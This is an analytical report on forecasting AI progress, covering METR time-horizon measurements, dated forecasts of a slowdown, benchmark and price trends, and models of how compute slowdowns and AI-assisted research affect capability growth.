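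In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a regular delay. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Suppose a developer produces a new model every four months and each is better than the last by the same factor. The growth rate is then *G*/*T*, where *G* is the logarithm of that factor and *T* is the length of the cycle. Adding two months to the cycle cuts the growth rate by 33%, to 4/6 of its old value, and adding three months cuts it by 43%, to 4/7.

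The table applies this to a measure of performance that improves 1.5-fold with each model.

| Wait | Length of cycle | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 3.4-fold | 38-fold |
| 2 months | 6 months | 2.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 3 months | 7 months | 2.0-fold | 8-fold |

The four-month cycle is an assumption, and the same wait would have a smaller effect if the cycle were longer. The proposal also covers only much stronger models. If every second model triggered a wait, the cut would be 20% to 27%.

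The gain per model might also change, because developers could keep doing other research during the wait and new chips would keep arriving. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, it grows 1.6-fold in four months and twofold in six. A developer that turned all the extra compute and research into a better next model would release fewer models with larger improvements, and its growth rate might hardly change. The 33% to 43% cut is therefore near the upper end of the wait's effect, unless the wait also discouraged investment. But the proposal is meant to stop a strong model from speeding up work on its successor, and if AI does much of that work, other research would make up for less of the lost time.

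Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement between two countries to stop improving their most advanced AI. Chips continue to accumulate during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes work can advance. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the trailing country would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it resumed work at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it resumed after two years. As the pause continues, each country has less time to detect and respond to a violation, and voluntary cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months. Gan does not present these figures as estimates.

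In such a pause, AI capability would level off while installed compute kept growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever developers do, which would give them about nine times as much after 19 months. That assumption is doubtful for a long pause. Chips and buildings already on order would keep arriving for a year or two because of the long lead times that Edelman and Ho describe, but investors would have less reason to order more if developers could not sell better models. Capability could therefore recover rapidly after a short pause, but a pause of several years would probably slow the growth of compute too.

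## Slowdown forecasts compared with measured capabilities and prices

Shortages, cautious investors and regulators mostly affect AI's inputs, so a forecaster has to look at outputs to find out whether AI itself has improved more slowly. One such output is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Since METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, began publishing time horizons in March 2025, they have grown faster than the original trend implied, and most forecasts of an imminent slowdown have failed. However, a time horizon is a statistical estimate and is much harder to measure than the number of chips.

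### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI models on the same tasks for METR's original paper. METR introduced a suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people typically attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. METR has no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's figure instead.

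METR then fits a curve to each model's results. If *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂ *t*

A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The left side, the logit of *p*, is zero when *p* is 50%, so the time horizon is 2 to the power of *α*/*β*. For example, if *α* is 4.2 and *β* is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes, and the model has a 23% chance on a task four times as long. With this *β*, each increase of 0.6 in *α* doubles the horizon. The fits do not use release dates, so the method does not assume exponential growth over time.

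The horizon measures task difficulty, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks about that long, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

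### The trend since 2019

The table shows how estimates of the doubling time have changed. The figures for Time Horizon 1.1 come from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2019–2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6-fold |
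| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The November figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour. Extending the seven-month trend from there would have given only about 7 hours by November 2026.

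METR noted in 2025 that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points for this. A four-month doubling time would have given a forecast of 32 hours. The recent trend thus gave a much better forecast than the long one, the opposite of what Farmer and Lafond found for technology costs. The forecast was also much less certain, since a three-month doubling time would have given 100 hours and a five-month doubling time 16 hours.

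Time horizons grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, with the doubling time falling from about 185 days to 135, but there was no very large jump of the kind some people had thought possible. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for horizons reaching eight hours by then. GPT-5 had reached little more than a quarter of that.

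Comparing individual readings from different task sets can suggest a slowdown that may not exist. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A rise from 12 to 27 hours by November implies a doubling time of about eight months. But the 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks, and METR considers readings above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. The 27-hour reading came from different tasks. A trend fitted to many models is a safer guide to the growth rate than these two readings.

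### Whether capabilities accelerated

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the apparent acceleration was real and whether it extended beyond METR's tasks. It used four measures: the logarithm of the time horizon, Epoch AI's general capabilities index, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

They fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so they judged the curves by their forecasts. They fitted each curve to the early data, compared its predictions with the next six months of results, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

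The best forecasts came from fitting two separate lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first appeared in late 2024. A single straight line did worse on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as older models. The growth rate remained uncertain because several accelerating curves forecast almost as well.

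On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Models taking the test get five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend could easily go undetected. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning best, and the speedup may be smaller in other fields.

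Statistical fit alone also does little to predict what comes next. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The curves matched past data equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR rejects a logistic curve because the data show no slowing, so small differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

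### Dated forecasts and their results

Forecasts made before the data arrived are a stronger test. The table compares each forecast with the trend forecasters could have extended at the time and with what METR later measured.

| Made in | Forecast | What the trend implied | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Pretraining has plateaued, taken to mean slower AI progress | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.4 months in 2025, to August | Wrong |
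| August 2025 | No eightfold rise in the 80% horizon in the rest of 2025 | About twofold at most | Less than threefold | Right |
| Early 2026 | Doubling time back to 7 months by the end of 2026 | Every 3.5 months | Every 3.6 months in November | Wrong |
| January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Just under 20 hours | Up to 27 hours in November | Close |
| March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | Nearly 70 hours | Up to 27 hours in November | Too high so far |

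#### The pretraining plateau

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters in November 2024 that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Many people took such statements to mean that AI progress was about to slow.

Capabilities improved faster instead. Sutskever may still have been right about pretraining, which was all his statement covered. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time and gave developers another way to use more compute. Similarly, multicore chips were ready soon after processor clock speeds stopped rising. A forecaster who correctly identified the limit on pretraining but ignored reasoning models would have predicted a slowdown when progress sped up.

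#### The reinforcement learning forecast

An early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong was more precise, predicting that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. It attributed the recent speedup to reinforcement learning, which developers could scale up very quickly because it had started from a small share of training compute. If that share starts at 5%, reinforcement learning can grow 20-fold before it uses all the compute, and after that it can grow only as fast as the total.

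The mechanism is plausible and resembles the limit on the largest developers' share of the world's chips. But in November METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months, almost exactly the recent pace that the author expected to end. A slowdown in 2027 would still fit the author's broader forecast. The reinforcement learning limit may take effect later, or another source of progress may have offset it. That source could be AI's own contribution to AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR considers this contribution the main reason progress at Anthropic has stayed about twice as fast as before.

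The best simple forecast here was that the growth rate would stay the same. This version of the no-change forecast seemed the most suitable for AI after the experiments on contrary series.

#### Two forecasts by the same person

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance of falling between about 15 and 40 hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the figure because growth might have sped up. After the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

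The January forecast now looks much better. If the best models continue on METR's trend from 27 hours in late November, they will reach about 35 hours by the end of December, still within the forecast's range.

The growth rate in Cotra's March forecast was reasonable. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December requires a doubling about every three and a half months, which is very close to METR's later estimate. The starting point was the larger problem, because extending METR's 3.6-month trend backward from 27 hours gives four to five hours in February, not 12. Either the 12-hour reading was too high or the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length.

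The new tasks also make it uncertain whether the March forecast was right. Cotra was predicting results on tasks like those in the old suite, and doubted that METR would build enough long tasks to measure those results. Building them is expensive because timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work.

#### A correct forecast against acceleration

Some skeptical forecasts have done well. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, included a curve in which the horizon at 80% success reached four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes. A commenter called β-redex on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon in 2025. The best 80% horizon measured by METR later reached 1 hour and 10 minutes, less than three times GPT-5's.

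This skeptic doubted a large departure from the trend, whereas the failed slowdown forecasts predicted a break in the trend. Five forecasts are far too few to estimate how often either kind succeeds. They also overlap in time, so one unusually good year for AI affects how several of them are judged.

### Unequal steps in the time horizon

A doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and let the data determine a function *f* that converts human time to difficulty:

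ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × *f*(log₂ *t*)

To raise its horizon from *t*₁ to *t*₂, a model's *α* has to increase by

*β* × (*f*(log₂ *t*₂) − *f*(log₂ *t*₁))

If *f* is nearly flat between two task lengths, a small improvement lengthens the horizon a lot. Nguyen and Fithian found such a region between about 2 and 30 minutes, and difficulty rose almost steadily outside it. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their models also predicted success on withheld tasks better than a standard version of METR's method did.

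The flat region could explain part of the acceleration since 2023. GPT-4, released that year, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and the best models passed 30 minutes before reaching an hour in March 2025. Between 4 and 30 minutes, a modest gain in ability could raise the horizon quickly. But the flat region can't explain the rapid growth since March 2025, which was all above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizon has grown exponentially.

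Another flat region may lie ahead. Cotra argues that month-long software projects often consist of smaller pieces that different people could do, so an AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on much longer ones. The time horizon could then jump with little change in the AI. METR tries to avoid this by excluding tasks that people could trivially split into independent parts, but few very long tasks can't be split at all. An unusually hard range of task lengths would instead make steady progress look like a slowdown.

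### How far the human timings could mislead

METR treats its figures for how long each task takes a human as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) instead allows for failed attempts, small numbers of people and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the same holds for the 3.6-month estimate, the true figure is between about 3.2 and 4 months, well below seven.

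The horizons are much less certain than the doubling time. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time is steadier because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 in either direction would put METR's 27 hours between 12 and 62 hours, so the true value could fall outside Cotra's January range but would still be below the March figure of 100 hours.

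An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the slope. For example, METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need, and the horizon has grown faster than the chart shows.

Choices in the statistical model can have similar effects. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' horizons by less. At the November growth rate, a 20% reduction equals only a little over a month of progress. But METR warns that results become more sensitive to such choices as models master the available tasks, so the newest points, which matter most for detecting a slowdown, are the least reliable.

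### Percentage scores near the maximum

Tests scored as percentages have a different problem, since scores must flatten as they approach 100%. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

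The logit that METR uses for success rates can also put such scores on a scale without a maximum:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On this scale, 2.5% is −3.66 and 41.3% is −0.35, a rise of 3.31 in 13 months. The table shows what happens if the logit keeps rising at that rate.

| Date | Logit | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (actual) | −3.66 | 2.5% | – |
| November 2026 (actual) | −0.35 | 41.3% | 38.8 |
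| December 2027 | 2.96 | 95.1% | 53.8 |
| January 2029 | 6.27 | 99.8% | 4.7 |

The gain in percentage points grows and then shrinks almost to zero, even though progress on the logit scale is constant. Someone who looked only at the last two scores would think AI had stopped improving.

Other ways of extending the same two scores give very different forecasts. Adding 38.8 points every 13 months brings the score to 100% in about 20 months, while multiplying it by 16.5 every 13 months takes it past 100% in about four. Extrapolating on the logit scale keeps the score below 100%, but two points can't show that AI progress follows a straight line on that scale. Developers also don't always test under the same conditions. The 41.3% was for high effort, and Anthropic's own table gives about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

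The logit transformation is unreliable for high scores because some test questions are faulty or impossible. Suppose one model scores 80% and the next 88%. If the real maximum is 100%, the logit rises by 0.6. If a tenth of the questions are impossible, both scores need to be divided by 0.9 first, and the logit then rises by 1.7. The same eight points could represent nearly three times as much progress. Epoch AI makes this kind of correction for WeirdML and also subtracts the score a model could get by guessing.

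### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

A trend on checkable tasks can continue while AI improves more slowly at other work. In its November update, METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap in ability at one point in time, but not whether it is widening or narrowing.

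The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the gap is widening. He compares benchmark forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI for work. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

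METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work and expects horizons to differ between fields by several orders of magnitude, so a large gap in level would not be surprising. Naam's benchmark figures may also be too high, since they are conversions from Epoch AI's capabilities index rather than METR measurements. For the leading model in September, the conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, whereas METR's figure of 27 hours is for 50% success. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds, 27 hours at 50% corresponds to about 5 hours at 80%.

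The slower growth is the more important claim, because a constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged. But June to October is only four months, barely more than one doubling on METR's trend. Employees may also have given AI harder work as it improved, which would hold down its success rate. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to assume that the 3.6-month doubling time applies to ordinary work, but it covers too short a period to establish a different trend.

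### Prices at a fixed level of performance

AI prices have also kept falling despite the chip shortage. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's data, improved about 2.3-fold a year.

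The rate of price decline depends heavily on the score a forecaster chooses. The price of answering a PhD-level science question with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year, far above the overall estimate. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, from March 2025, found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and level of performance.

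Part of this spread probably comes from when the measurement starts. The first model to reach a new level is often large and expensive, and smaller models soon match it on the test. A forecaster who starts the series at that first model and extends the initial price drop is likely to predict too fast a fall later. Small models may also match a larger model's score without being as useful. The price of useful work would then fall more slowly than the price of reaching that score.

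Shortages of chips and the memory they need push prices up. If developers passed on all of the 30% rise in chip rental prices in early 2026, the price of a fixed level of performance would fall 10-fold in a year instead of 13-fold, a delay of about five weeks. Chip prices would have to rise 3.6-fold every year to halve the rate of decline on a logarithmic scale. Scarcity on the scale seen so far is therefore a good reason to forecast higher chip rents, but only weak evidence that the price of a fixed level of performance will stop falling.

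Customers' total spending can still rise while this price falls. A company that moves from asking short questions to running agents for hours uses far more computing. A company that always wants the best available model doesn't benefit fully from cheaper versions of last year's models. A forecast of AI companies' revenue therefore needs a separate estimate of how much customers will use AI.

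## Models of how slower compute growth would slow AI progress

Forecasting the time horizon under an expected compute slowdown requires a model of how compute improves AI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

### Deriving the proportional model

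The first equation describes how good a single AI model is:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

*Y* is the time horizon at 50% success, and *C* is the compute used to train the model. *A* is the quality of the algorithms. If *A* doubles, developers can train an equally good model with half the compute. Researchers call the product *A* × *C* effective compute. *F* is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon.

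From this equation, the growth of the horizon is

growth of *Y* = *ε* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

Growth here means the yearly change in a quantity's natural logarithm. The elasticity *ε* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

The second equation describes research on algorithms and comes from a standard economic model of innovation:

log(growth of *A*) = constant + *λ* log *E* − *β* log *A*

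*E* is experimental compute, which researchers use to try out new methods. A higher *λ* means that extra experiments speed up research more. A higher *β* means that the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster as algorithms get better.

If *A* grows at a steady rate, the left side is constant, so the two changing terms on the right must cancel. That requires *λ* × growth of *E* to equal *β* × growth of *A*, or

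growth of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth of *E*

Algorithms can therefore keep improving at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. When compute growth changes, algorithmic progress takes time to settle at its new rate, but Whitfill and colleagues expect this delay to be fairly short and ignore it.

If training and experiments each use a fixed share of a developer's compute, *C* and *E* grow at the same rate, and the equations combine into

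growth of *Y* = *ε* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of compute

From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates, so the multiplier between them must have been constant too. Whitfill and colleagues assume it will stay constant. They estimate *ε* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β*, which together give a multiplier of about 0.89. When compute grows 3.8-fold a year, the horizon then grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months.

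### How long the delays would be

Suppose the horizon is 2 hours, about what GPT-5 had in 2025. Reaching 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, would take log₂(167/2), or about 6.4, doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is 45 months. If compute's logarithmic growth rate halves at the start, each doubling takes 14 months and the total is 89 months.

A later slowdown causes less delay. If compute growth halves after two years, the horizon reaches 167 hours in about 65 months. It reaches 20 hours before the slowdown begins, so that milestone isn't delayed.

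Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, as reported in 2025. In this scenario, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than on the old trend. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon at any given time, so more of its growth to one month happens after the slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative.

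### A test on two families of models

The model requires *ε* to stay the same as compute increases. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. If *ε* is constant and *A* is fixed, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope for both families.

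They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks, which gave them 30 data points. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The trend leveled off somewhat at the top, perhaps because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 94.9%, but some leveling off remained.

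The leveling off matters a lot for long forecasts. When Whitfill and colleagues let *ε* decline with compute, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. They don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families.

It also tests only the first equation. Comparing finished models of different sizes can't show whether algorithmic progress would slow if researchers had less compute for experiments, and half of the predicted slowdown depends on that.

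### Whether compute caused the past growth

Compute and the time horizon grew together, but staff and spending also grew over the same years, so we can't tell from these trends alone how much the growth in compute lengthened the time horizon. The historical data would look the same even if researchers could have found better algorithms at the same rate with much less growth in compute.

The table shows how much this matters when annual growth in compute slows from fourfold to twofold, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale. In the first row, algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate.

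| What drives algorithmic progress | Fall in horizon growth | New doubling time | Time from 2 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something unaffected by the slowdown | 26% | 9.5 months | 61 months |
| Compute and researchers, with staff growth unchanged | 45% | 12.7 months | 81 months |
| Compute alone | 50% | 14 months | 89 months |

Without a slowdown the total is 45 months, so the delay ranges from 16 to 44 months, depending on an assumption that can't be tested with past growth rates. The 3.5-fold figure is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold.

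The middle row comes from an appendix in which Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the second equation. They give labor twice the weight of experimental compute in research, but the result changes little because in their model OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6-fold a year, so labor accounts for little of the past growth in the horizon.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites higher estimates of staff growth, two- to threefold a year for leading developers. With those figures and fourfold compute growth, horizon growth would fall by 36% to 40%. But a funding shortage would probably slow hiring as well as chip purchases, which would bring that reduction back toward 50%.

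The labor version also assumes that researchers can partly make up for missing compute. If every new idea needs a large experiment, extra researchers would mostly wait for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers and compute can replace each other, using data on four developers from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

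Developers could soften a slowdown by changing how they divide their compute. Final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If its research compute stopped growing, OpenAI could raise that share to 40% and train a model with four times as much compute. With an *ε* of 0.45, this would nearly double the time horizon. But it would leave a third less compute for experiments, and OpenAI could quadruple the share only once.

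### The ratio has already changed

The proportional model fits the recent data poorly. The horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, so its logarithmic growth rate almost doubled. If that rate had stayed proportional to compute growth, compute growth would have had to rise from fourfold to about 15-fold a year, far more than the spending and chip data show.

Some other cause must have contributed, and reasoning models are one candidate. They would count as a change in *A* or in the kind of compute that matters, which the model doesn't represent separately.

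A forecaster could keep the proportional model and use the new, higher ratio. Halving compute growth would then lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2. A one-month horizon (167 hours) is 2.6 doublings from METR's latest figure of 27 hours, so reaching it would take 19 months instead of nine and a half. The same proportional slowdown causes a delay of less than a year, compared with almost four years in the original example. The paper's delays of four and seven years therefore look too long for a one-month horizon, even if its account of compute is right.

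But the ratio held for six years before it changed, and it could change again. Whether it rises or falls next depends largely on how much AI is contributing to AI research.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Whitfill and colleagues state that their model excludes an explosion in AI progress driven by software alone, because only compute limits research in the model. If AI systems do more and more of the research, effective labor could grow much faster than human staff. In the version with labor, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, effective labor would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep the horizon growing at its old rate.

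The best evidence on AI's contribution comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. They compared the recent rate of progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

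| Basis of the estimate | Recent progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress has gone from a rate of 1 to a rate of 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI would be about 1.2.

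The speedup in research itself must be larger than twofold. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI's help doesn't directly give Anthropic more chips or data. The first equation adds the growth of compute (*C*) to the growth of algorithms (*A*). If compute keeps growing fourfold a year and algorithms had been improving 3.5-fold a year, doubling the sum requires algorithms to improve about 50-fold a year, three times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

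This speedup was larger than some well-informed forecasters expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The estimate was about 1.7 using public models alone and about 1.9 when models that Anthropic used internally were included, so forecasters who follow only public releases may notice an acceleration late.

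The size of the effect and AI's share of it are both uncertain. The measurements cover tasks with clear answers, and scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are approaching the maximum. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. If the first explanation is right, the measured acceleration at Anthropic is too high.

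Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. A forecaster would need these to work out how a compute shortage would affect Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the redacted material, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check that finding against the evidence.

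AI's help with research also depends on compute, because the AI systems doing the work run on chips. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work by AI grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. A severe chip shortage would therefore reduce both the supply of AI systems doing research and the experiments they could run.

### How strong the feedback would have to be

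Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Whether this loop could keep progress accelerating without more compute or staff depends on how much of each improvement comes back as further improvement. Cunningham and colleagues calculate this by multiplying three numbers:

1. How much better algorithms get when research effort rises by 1%. They use 1%, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year.
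2. How many points Epoch AI's capabilities index rises when the natural logarithm of effective compute rises by 1. They use 6.5.
3. How much one more point on the index raises research effort. This is the least certain of the three.

The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of the three values is above 1. Given the first two, the third must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

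Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive after the company's models gained 16 points. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9%, or 0.6 of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also expect that recent points increased productivity more than earlier ones.

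A strength of 0.6 means that an initial improvement leads to another 0.6 as large, then one 0.36 as large, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the original improvement. For the proportional model, this means that as long as the loop's strength is constant and below 1, feedback multiplies the growth that comes from compute and staff but doesn't replace it. If the growth of both inputs halves, the rate of AI progress eventually halves too, though it starts out higher than it would without feedback.

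METR's finding fits this kind of loop. In the same calculation, a strength of 0.5 would eventually double the rate of progress. A doubled rate is therefore not enough to show that AI progress could continue without growth in compute, but it doesn't rule that out either, because the loop may still be getting stronger. In METR (2026), a note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham say they can't exclude a long and rapid acceleration.

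The loop could weaken as it runs, for example because AI may improve some parts of training much more than others. Suppose two necessary steps each use half of the compute, and AI reduces the first step's share to almost nothing. The whole process then becomes only about twice as efficient, and further work on the first step adds almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts".

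Some algorithms may also pay off only at larger scales. In one study they cite, algorithmic efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest training scales but only 1.5-fold a year at small ones. They illustrate the extreme case with this formula for capability, where *T* is training compute:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*. After that, progress stops until developers get more compute, however many ideas their AI systems produce. If AI research works even partly like this, a compute slowdown would slow progress more than the calculation with the 15% threshold implies.

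The loop could also extend to compute, because better models bring in more revenue, which developers can spend on chips. Whitfill and colleagues take the path of compute as given, so a forecaster who uses their model should ask whether chip purchases would still slow if AI's potential revenue surged.

### The AI Futures Model and a tenfold cut

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a larger model that includes both opposing forces. The model starts from METR's time-horizon trend and estimates how much effective compute AI needs to fully automate coding. Slower growth in compute and staff slows the trend, while automated research speeds it up. The model also allows each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last.

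Coding is only part of research in this model. AI also has to acquire "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Once AI writes all the code, further gains in coding matter less and less because researchers lack the compute to run all the experiments they could program. Better taste can still help because researchers learn more from each experiment. If taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, progress can keep speeding up without more compute.

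The outcomes range from superintelligence within months of fully automated research to an acceleration that fades until developers get more compute. Many of the parameters are guesses, and the modelers adjust the output by judgment. Eli Lifland, one of them, moved his median forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and for data shortages it leaves out. These dates predate METR's assessment of Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the group has since updated its timelines.

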